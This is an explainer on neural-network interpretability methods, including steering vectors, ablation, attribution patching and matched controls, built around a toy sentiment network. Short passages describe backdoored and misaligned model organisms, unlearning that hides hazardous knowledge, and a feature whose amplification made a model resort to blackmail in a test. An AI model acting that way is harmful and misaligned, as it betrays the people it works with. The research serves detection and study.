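and that E is 10 on one input and 0 on the other. E therefore changes the score by 3. At E = 10, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. At E = 0, the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 10. One remedy is to average the gradient over many points between the two activations. Here the gradient is 1 for the first three tenths of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.3 and the estimate is 10 × 0.3 = 3, which is correct.

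Changing several units together causes further errors, because units that can substitute for one another may each have a gradient near zero. Activation patching is the reliable but slower alternative. It copies the activations from one input to the other and measures the result.

### What the pair leaves out

Multiplying a unit's activation difference by the gradient gives zero when the difference is zero, even if the unit affects the answer. Suppose we compare P1, which contains "good", with N2, which contains "not good". A is 10 in both reviews, B is 0 in both and C is 4 in both. Only D differs, and D has no effect. Yet the two scores are +2 and −2, and zeroing C would reverse both answers.

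These reviews differ in g, the part of the network that detects negation. In a real model, g would have its own units, and this pair would be a good way to find them, but it would hide C, which detects the word that g acts on. The original pairs reveal C and hide g, because g is the same for both members of each pair. Similarly, the answer to both the Dallas and San Francisco prompts is a capital, so neurons that represent "capital" should mostly cancel, although Arora and colleagues found several of them in the Dallas circuit. A low score therefore means only that a unit does not account for the contrast. The unit could be equally necessary for both inputs.

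A paired comparison can mislead when the inputs differ in more than the researcher intended. If hard arithmetic problems contain longer numbers than easy ones, a unit that responds to the number of digits will look like a unit for mathematical effort. Such differences are easier to avoid in short, artificial texts than in natural data.

Zhou used photographs to look for a representation of fear in a vision-language model and test whether it affects the model's judgement of earthquake damage. If the frightening photographs showed ruined buildings and the happy ones did not, a comparison between them would partly measure the presence of disasters rather than fear. Zhou therefore removed images related to disasters, construction or conflict, along with a few near-duplicates. This excluded 45 per cent of the fear images and 41 per cent of the sad ones, compared with 7 per cent of the happy ones.

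Zhou had planned to separate fear from sadness by arousal, assuming that fear is more intense. But in the images that remained after filtering, the average arousal rating was lower for fear (3.41) than for sadness (3.75). Researchers can check for such mismatches before recording any activations by comparing the groups on every labelled property.

### Using the mean difference to steer

If the mean difference captures what separates two kinds of input, adding it to the model's activations should push the model from one kind towards the other. *Contrastive activation addition* does this with all the coordinates of the residual stream at once. Each training example has a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that shows the desired behaviour and an answer y⁻ that doesn't. The *steering vector* is

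s = average of [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)] over the training examples

where h is the residual stream at one layer, read at the answer token. To steer the model, one adds λs to the residual stream at that layer, with λ controlling the strength.

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues used a similar subtraction to obtain *persona vectors*, directions for traits such as sycophancy. They prompted a model to answer the same questions with and without the trait, and took the difference between the average activations on the two sets of responses. These responses can differ in almost every word, so they are much less closely matched than inputs that differ only in one answer token.

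In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive activation addition on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. They calculated each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. For each test prompt, they measured how much steering raised the model's raw score for the desired answer relative to the other answer.

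The average effect across behaviours was positive, but steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the test prompts. This share ranged from 3 per cent for one behaviour to 50 per cent for another. At 50 per cent, knowing that the vector works on average does not help predict whether it will make the desired answer more or less likely on a particular prompt.

A small training set is unlikely to be the cause. When Braun and colleagues drew new samples of 200 to 500 examples, the resulting vectors were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) More data would make the average more precise, but it would not reduce the differences between individual examples.

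The toy network can reproduce this kind of failure. Suppose we calculate the steering vector from pairs 1 and 3, the plainly worded reviews. Both pairs give the same vector, which adds 4 to C and 4 to D. Adding it raises the score by 4 on the six reviews without negation, as intended. On the four reviews with negation, C's effect is reversed and the score falls by 4, so P2 drops from +2 to −2 and the network classifies it as negative. The average change over the ten reviews is +0.8, even though the score falls for four of them.

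With all five pairs, C drops out of the average, and the vector subtracts 1.6 from B and adds 4 to D. This raises every score by 1.6, so the effect is more consistent. But on nine of the ten reviews, it does this by pushing B to −1.6, a value B never takes in normal operation. Reliable steering therefore doesn't prove that the vector represents how the network normally tells the two kinds of review apart.

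Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training data that predict how well a vector will work. The first is how closely the individual differences match the direction of their average. When they match closely, steering has a larger effect and fewer reversals. The second is how well the vector separates the two sets of activations. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line between the two means. The two sets didn't overlap at all for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but overlapped considerably for the hardest.

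Both checks use only the training activations, so they take little extra work and seem well worth making. They can still miss problems if the training examples are too similar. In the toy network, pairs 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 1, which gives no sign of trouble with reviews that contain negation, whereas pairs 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0, which would have been a warning. Even 0 makes the vector look better than it should, because the similarity would be −1 without D.

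Changing the prompt format did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which differed in whether they included a filled-in answer, an instruction, or five worked examples. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. Yet vectors from the same examples in different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, so quite different directions can change the same behaviour about equally well. The largest coordinates of any one vector therefore don't reliably identify the units that represent the behaviour.

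These results came from one model and questions with two possible answers. Tan and colleagues had found similar problems in 2024 in both Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. According to the 2026 thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. This suggests that the difficulty depends more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

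Tan and colleagues traced part of the unreliability to the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No". This preference remained even when the training data had equal numbers of each. Steering was also consistently weaker when the prompt included instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. Vectors carried over best to new prompts when the model already tended to show the behaviour without steering.

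Steering may change the average in the right direction without discriminating between inputs. Zhou calculated a direction for fear from the emotional photographs and added it while the model assessed 65 buildings damaged by earthquakes. The model then flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings (75.7 per cent), up from 10 (27.0 per cent). Neither a random direction of the same size nor a direction for happiness had a significant effect. But Zhou's analysis shows that the model became more likely to call any building unsafe and somewhat worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. The reported figures imply that it also flagged about ten of the 28 safe buildings, up from none.

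Zhou also used the same photographs to select individual neurons. Suppressing these neurons impaired the model's recognition of emotions, but they contributed nothing to the effect on the building assessments. Units selected by contrasting inputs in one task may therefore be necessary for that task without explaining the corresponding steering vector's effect on another.

### Comparing a finetuned model with its base

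Instead of giving one model two inputs, one can give the same input to two models. Finetuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular purpose. It starts from the weights of a base model, so each neuron in the finetuned model has a counterpart in the original. The difference is

dᵤ(x) = activation of unit u in the finetuned model on x − activation of unit u in the base model on x

Comparing a model before and after finetuning on the same inputs avoids the problem of matching inputs. Any difference in a neuron's activation must result from the finetuning, though not necessarily from a change to that neuron. If finetuning alters a neuron in layer 3, neurons in later layers may receive different values and respond differently, even if their own weights haven't changed.

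Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of finetuned and base models in this way. They used *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave when the input contains a certain trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that appear unrelated to that trait. The comparison helped them find neurons behind the trained behaviour and build methods for detecting it from the weights. They concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If that holds generally, a description of a neuron in the base model should remain useful after finetuning.

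They also studied models after "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A large difference in activation would not show that the facts had gone here, since it could equally come from neurons that now stop the model from using them.

Finetuning can leave traces in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the finetuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* calculated the difference in activations between finetuned and base models on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this difference to a model's activations made it produce text that revealed the format and general content of the finetuning data. An AI agent with access to these results was much better at working out what a model had been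 finetuned to do.

Comparing the finetuned model's activations on two inputs could easily miss such a trace. If finetuning adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every text, subtracting the activations on one text from those on another removes that vector, just as it removes A from the toy network. The vector remains if we instead subtract the base model's activations from the finetuned model's on the same text.

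However, the trace may be peculiar to narrow training. The researchers suspect that it is a form of overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data mostly removed the trace. They warn that narrowly finetuned models may be a poor guide to broader finetuning, such as training a model to chat. A method that exposes behaviour deliberately planted in a model organism may therefore be much less effective when the behaviour comes from a large and varied dataset.

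Comparing learned features between two models takes an extra step, because sparse autoencoders trained separately on each model would not have matching features. A *crosscoder* instead learns one set of features from both models together, some shared and some exclusive to one model. The exclusive features should show what finetuning changed, but a preliminary report in the Transformer Circuits Thread found that they tend to be polysemantic and active on many inputs, which makes them hard to interpret. Experiments with toy models suggest that the method itself causes this. The number of features is limited, and a shared feature helps explain the activations of both models, so an exclusive feature has to explain more of a single model's activations to be included. A polysemantic exclusive feature is therefore not good evidence that finetuning created a polysemantic unit.

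Differences in activation also don't show changes in how a unit affects the network's score. Suppose that finetuning the toy network changes only D's output weight, from 0 to −1. All four units have the same activations as before on every review, so every difference is 0. But each positive review now scores 2 − 5 = −3, and the network classifies all ten reviews as negative. Detecting this change requires comparing what each unit adds to the score in the two models.

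## Testing whether the network relies on the selected units

The summaries and comparisons above identify units that look important. To find out whether the network relies on them, a researcher has to change their activations and measure the effect on the output. As Yavuz's capital-city test showed, the result can depend on the replacement value, because each value makes for a slightly different test.

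| Method | What replaces the activation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the unit adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | the unit's average over a dataset | Does the output depend on departures from the average? |
| Peak ablation | the unit's most common value | Does the output depend on departures from the usual value? |
| Resampling | its value on a randomly chosen input | Does the output depend on the unit's response to this particular input? |
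| Activation patching | its value on a chosen input, often a matched one | Does the unit carry part of the difference between these two inputs? |

The table shows how many answers out of ten the toy network gets right when we alter one unit at a time. The resampling figures are averages over all possible replacements. In the patching column, each review takes the altered unit's value from its partner.

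| Unit | Zero | Mean | Peak | Resampling | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.6 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.6 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A matters only under zero ablation, because its value never varies. B costs the network only N5 under zero, mean or peak ablation.

For C, zero and mean ablation cause similar numbers of errors, but on different reviews. Zeroing C makes the network treat "good" as absent, so it misclassifies P1, P3, P5, N2 and N4. Setting C to its mean of 2.4 makes the network treat "good" as weakly present in every review, so it misclassifies the four that don't contain the word.

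Patching gives the clearest ranking here. Swapping C's activation between partners reverses both answers in four of the five pairs. The swap works because the partners match on negation. Patching from N2 into P1 would miss C, just as subtracting their activations did.

### How much the replacement matters in practice

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared these replacements on attention neurons, the individual numbers that an attention head computes before its output matrix. Most of these neurons have activations centred on zero, but a minority don't, and some have activations with two peaks. When there are two peaks, the mean can fall between them, at a value the neuron rarely takes. Peak ablation avoids this by sorting the activations into bins and using the midpoint of the fullest bin as the replacement value.

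The researchers replaced a random half of the attention neurons in four models. The table shows the percentage of each model's top predictions that were correct. OPT and Mistral predict the next token, RoBERTa predicts a hidden token, and ViT predicts the image category.

| Model | Unaltered | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0 to 29.9 |
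| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| ViT | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, but only by a small margin. At 90 per cent replacement in RoBERTa, it left accuracy lower than zero ablation did (6.4 against 11.2 per cent). The three fixed values probably gave similar results because they are nearly equal for most attention neurons. They may differ more for units that are never negative, or for steady units like A.

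Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablating a neuron does harm both by removing the information it provides and by giving later layers unusual values. Peak ablation is meant to reduce the second kind of harm. That is a sensible aim, but the best replacement for measuring reliance depends on the question, and isn't automatically the one that does the least damage.

Resampling did far more damage, partly because the replacement activations came from odd inputs, such as random characters or random pixels. Another reason is that resampling changes the activations more. If a unit's activations have variance σ², the mean squared change is σ² when each is replaced with the mean and 2σ² when each is replaced with an independent draw from the same distribution. For C, these values are 3.84 and 7.68. So one shouldn't compare the effect of resampling one unit with that of mean-ablating another.

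### Averaging the effects

An ablation gives one effect per input, so researchers have to aggregate the effects as well, and positive and negative effects can again cancel out. For example, zeroing C lowers four scores by 4, raises two by 4 and leaves the other four unchanged.

| Unit set to zero | Signed average change | Absolute average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 5 | 5 |
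| B | +0.8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| C | −0.8 | 2.4 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C matters no more than B by signed average, but three times as much by absolute average. Mean ablation makes signed averages even less useful, because the signed average effect of a unit with a fixed output weight, such as B, is always exactly zero. Setting B to its mean of 0.8 lowers nine scores by 0.8 each and raises N5's by 7.2, so the changes sum to zero.

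Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, average the sizes of the effects for this reason. They also define a *cancellation ratio*:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

The ratio is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. For zeroing C it is 1 − 8/24, or 0.67. The researchers measured it on 120 pairs of prompts in which the model had to identify who was receiving a drink, and reported that cancellation was frequent. They did not test how many important units a signed average would have missed.

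Even an absolute average can hide a unit that matters on only one input. Kramár and colleagues saw a few units that responded to a single name and had low averages. Similarly, B's average is 0.8 but its largest effect is 8, so it helps to report the largest effect too.

### Finding candidates without patching everything

Patching each unit separately often takes too much computation. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, and each would need its own run. Kramár and colleagues therefore start with *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of patching a unit by multiplying the difference in its activation by a gradient. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all units together. They then patch the units with the largest estimates to check those estimates.

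The check removes false positives, but it can't recover an important unit whose estimated effect is small. An estimate can be too small when a unit's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose these effects are +10 and −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the unit drops far down the list.

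Their remedy, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer and ignores that layer's contribution each time. It then adds up the absolute estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In an eleven-layer model, the example works out like this:

- Ignoring the unit's own layer gives 0.
- Ignoring the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10.
- Ignoring any one of the other nine layers gives 0.1.

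The result is 10.9 / 10 = 1.09. It is this close to the true effect by luck, but the method only needs to put the unit on the list for checking.

In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed on one pair of prompts about cities. The full method, AtP\*, which adds a correction for attention, helps less when averaging over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair and plain attribution patching for a larger set. They also patch random groups of the units left off the list to put a statistical upper limit on the importance of any missed unit.

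Later work tries to predict when the estimate will fail. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a unit whose activation changes by δ, with y′ and y″ the first and second derivatives of the output,

corrected estimate = δy′ + ½δ²y″

reliability score = |½δ²y″| / |δy′|

If y = a² and patching changes a from 1 to 3, then δ = 2, y′ = 2 and y″ = 2. The plain estimate is 4, but the true change is 8. The correction adds the missing 4. The reliability score is 1, meaning the omitted term is as large as the estimate. In practice, a researcher would compute the score for every unit and correct the estimate only where the score is high.

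Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from later layers. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own non-linear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the component's own curvature gave an error above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. But the method assumes that the output changes smoothly. In the earlier example, the score is the smaller of E and 3. When E changes from 10 to 0, a single correction still gives 0, while five steps give −2, which is closer to the true change of −3.

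### Does selectivity predict reliance?

If a summary identifies the units a network relies on, ablating the units with the highest values should reduce its performance the most. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested this for class selectivity by ablating single units in image classifiers. According to Leavitt and Morcos's summary of the results, highly selective units were no more important than unselective ones, and perhaps less so.

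Overall accuracy can hide damage to individual categories. If a classifier with 1,000 equally common categories stops recognising one of them entirely, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Later in 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that ablating a single unit barely affected overall accuracy but could significantly reduce accuracy on particular categories. A unit's selectivity predicted these category losses better than it predicted the change in overall accuracy. The "snow" unit that mattered for ski resorts fits this pattern.

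Redundancy could also hide the importance of selective units. Amjad and colleagues (2018) got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they ablated units one at a time, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they ablated units cumulatively. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. But Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ablated a well-known "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

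Leavitt and Morcos saw a more basic limitation. A trained network has learned to work with all its units present, so ablation can't show whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place. They tested this by changing the training. In outline, they added a penalty to the loss:

training loss = classification loss + λ × average class selectivity

When λ is above zero, training discourages selectivity. The networks needed very little selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance. In a follow-up, networks with less selectivity were also more robust to naturalistic corruptions of their inputs.

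This is good evidence that image classifiers can work without much class selectivity. But an ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it has, even if it could have been trained to work without them.

### Looking at what a unit connects to

A unit affects the output partly through other units, so its connections may predict its importance better than the inputs that activate it. In the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two learned features that fire on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

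That feature connects to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second feature connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which suggested that it would matter for a different question. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

The next test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group using different information. On the scale below, 0 means Claude always put the feature that changed the answer first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

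| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, an improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 means the right feature's average position moved from about 2.4 to about 2.1. The gain is modest and comes from only ten groups, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. They also chose features that looked alike, so top examples were bound to do badly. Still, the downstream information helped much more than the promoted tokens did.

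The same approach picked out one of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. Most connected to features for discussing desperation, but one connected to features for acting on it. Amplifying that one made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario, while amplifying the others had no effect.

### Random and magnitude-matched controls

Ablating enough units will damage any network, so a fall in accuracy means little without a comparison. The usual control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers and at the same positions, using the same replacement. Repeating this with many random groups shows how much the damage varies, which a single group cannot show. If the selected units mattered no more than random ones, they would do more damage than all of 19 random groups only one time in 20.

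Controls can change the conclusion. Le and Li's tests of CRANE included random neurons as a control, and the English neurons chosen by firing frequency looked unimportant for an English exam only when compared with them.

Random units are also a useful check when researchers train a classifier on the selected units' activations instead of ablating the units. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) used neurons from BERT to predict parts of speech. With 30 neurons, four selection methods gave 91 to 95 per cent accuracy, and random selection gave 81 per cent. With 100 neurons, the four methods gave 95 to 98 per cent, and random selection gave 92 per cent. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the classifier's ability to learn the task from almost any large enough set of neurons, so high accuracy without a random baseline is not strong evidence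 for the selected ones.

Random controls can be misleading in ablation tests because many selection methods favour very active units, and setting those units to zero changes the residual stream a lot. Suppose ten selected neurons have activations of about 6, ten random ones have activations of about 0.2, and all their output vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Zeroing the selected neurons changes the residual stream by about √10 × 6 = 19, while zeroing the random ones changes it by about 0.6. The selected group may do more damage simply because the change is 30 times as large.

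A *magnitude-matched control* removes this difference by pairing each selected unit with an unselected unit from the same layer whose ablation would change the residual stream by a similar amount. For zero ablation, the two units should have a similar average absolute activation multiplied by the length of the output vector. For mean ablation, the standard deviation of the activation is a better measure than its average absolute value, because replacing a steady activation with its average hardly changes it, however large it is.

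If the method has selected the most active neurons in every layer, as the search for keystone neurons does, no comparable neurons remain to use as a match. One could then add a random vector of the same length to the residual stream, much as Zhou did when testing the direction for fear.

A control matched on activity tests only whether the selection method found anything beyond activity. If the network relies on the selected units because they are very active, they will seem no more important than the matched units. It therefore makes sense to report random and matched controls together.

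### Units that only matter together

Testing units one at a time can miss the way they combine. On N2, which contains "not good", C is 4 and the negation signal g is −1. Here are the effects of zeroing C, setting g to +1, and doing both:

| Change to N2 | Score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | |
| C set to 0 | +2 | +4 |
| g set to +1 | +2 | +4 |
| Both | −2 | 0 |

The separate effects add up to +8, but the joint effect is 0. The difference, −8, is the *interaction*. It makes sense for this review because removing either "good" or "not" changes the meaning, while removing both leaves a review without "good", which this network classifies as negative.

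The second-order method of Zhang and Wang can describe this too. When several units change together, the expansion gains a term for each pair, equal to the product of the two changes and their mixed derivative. Here the changes are −4 for C and +2 for g, and the mixed derivative is 1, so the term is −8, which equals the interaction. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units, so ten thousand units have about 50 million pairs. Groups of three or more units can also interact.

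### Duplicates and backups

Suppose the toy network had a second sarcasm detector with the same activations as B, and the network subtracted the larger of the two activations. Zeroing either detector alone would leave N5's score at −6, because the other's activation would still be 8, so a unit-by-unit test would give both detectors a reliance of zero. Zeroing both would raise the score to +2 and change the answer.

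Patching in the opposite direction can reveal them. Copying the 8 from N5 into just one of the detectors on P5 lowers that review's score from +2 to −6. Kramár and colleagues distinguish these two directions:

- *Noising* runs the model on the input that shows the behaviour and replaces an activation with its value on a reference input. It tests whether the activation is necessary.
- *Denoising* runs the model on the reference input and inserts the activation from the first one. It tests whether the activation is sufficient.

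Denoising has the opposite weakness. If the network subtracted the *smaller* of the two detectors, raising one on P5 would not change the answer, but lowering one on N5 would. Testing both directions takes twice as much computation but detects both arrangements.

Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that some components that are normally inactive become active when an earlier one is removed. Suppose a unit adds 5 to the score, and a later unit adds an extra 4 when the first is missing. Ablating the first unit then lowers the score by only 1. Holding the later unit at its original value would show the full effect of 5.

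Both numbers are valid. The smaller one shows how much worse the network's answer would be if the unit were removed, which is what a researcher needs to know to delete a capability. The larger one shows what the unit normally contributes, which is probably what a researcher needs to know to explain an ordinary answer. A common shortcut measures only a unit's direct effect on the output, but this misses units that act through others. For example, a neuron at any token before the last has no direct effect on the next-token prediction.

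Facts seem to be spread across many neurons, which makes single-unit tests especially weak. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that one usually has to alter a large number of neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Those neurons tended to represent related concepts, so the mechanism was still interpretable. A small effect from ablating one of them is therefore poor evidence that it plays no part in recalling the fact.

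This doesn't contradict the Dallas work, where changing a single "say a capital" neuron was often enough to switch the answer from a capital to a state. That neuron affects which kind of answer the model gives, and a neuron can strongly influence that without storing any particular fact. A useful test would be to ablate increasingly large groups of related neurons and plot the model's performance. A sudden drop after many harmless removals would suggest that some neurons act as backups for others, while a steady decline would suggest that many neurons each contribute a little.

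### When patching a direction creates an effect

Instead of patching whole units, researchers sometimes patch a direction, a weighted combination of units, because a network may represent a concept that way. For a direction v of length 1, the patch changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

patched activation = original + (p_source − p_original) × v

where each p is the projection of that input's activations onto v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as if it had changed a concept, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction to represent the concept.

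The illusion needs two ingredients. A *disconnected* direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. A *dormant* direction could affect the output but has the same value on both inputs. The toy network has one of each, in D and A. Let v give them equal weight, and patch from the positive P1 into the negative N1:

1. On P1, A is 10 and D is 5, so the projection is 15/√2.
2. On N1, A is 10 and D is 1, so the projection is 11/√2.
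3. The difference is 4/√2. Multiplying it by v adds 2 to each unit, so A becomes 12 and D becomes 3.
4. The rise in A adds 1 to the score, which goes from −2 to −1.

The patch moved the score towards "positive", but only by pushing A to a value it never takes. If A's output weight were above 1 instead of 0.5 (with the constant adjusted to match), the answer would flip. Patching both units completely sets A to 10 and D to 5, and changes nothing.

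Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a real language model. They searched for a single direction that, when patched, would change which name the model gave in a sentence, and found one in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are common in MLP layers, which have many combinations of neurons whose outputs cancel. A search for the direction with the largest effect can easily find one of them.

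Such a result could also mean that the layer contains two directions that both represent the concept and normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely in so many layers. They also found a direction for the same task that passed further tests, so not every patched direction has this problem. A useful precaution is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. In the toy network, that leaves only A, and the effect disappears because A is 10 on both inputs.

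### When ranking methods agree

Because tests can mislead in so many ways, one might instead trust the units that several methods select. Fan and colleagues used this agreement to score six methods for ranking neurons by their relation to a concept, such as a part of speech, in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. *Probeless* subtracts a neuron's average activation on other words from its average on words with the concept. *IoU* measures how much a neuron's high activations overlap with the concept. The other four train classifiers on the activations.

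For the top neurons S₁ and S₂ chosen by two methods, the overlap is

overlap = number of neurons in both sets / number of neurons in either set

Each method's *AvgOverlap* is its average overlap with the other methods. A second score, *NeuronVote*, compares a method's choices with a combined ranking in which higher positions earn more votes. These are the results for parts of speech in BERT:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
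|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net classifier | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso classifier | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian classifier | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random selection | 0.021 | 0.021 |

All six methods agreed with one another far more than random selection did, so they were detecting a real pattern in the activations. An overlap of 0.269 between two lists of 50 means they share about 21 neurons. The simplest method, a difference between two averages, performed best.

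Fan and colleagues treat the link between agreement and correctness as a hypothesis, which is appropriate because the scores involve no ablation. All six methods start from the same activations and labels, so they can agree and still be wrong. In the toy network, Probeless and IoU would both rank D first for positive reviews, and a classifier would probably choose it too, even though D has no effect on the output.

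The scores also depend on which methods are in the panel. The lasso, ridge and elastic-net methods are all linear classifiers with different penalties, and elastic net combines the penalties of the other two, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated methods. A new method that found important neurons the others had missed would get a low score. Because of redundancy, two methods could also each find a different but equally good set of neurons.

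Disagreement between selection methods may be more useful than agreement because it suggests an experiment. If Probeless and the lasso classifier share 20 of their top 50 neurons, a researcher can separately ablate the 30 neurons unique to each method and compare each result with matched controls. The 20 shared neurons also need to be tested this way.
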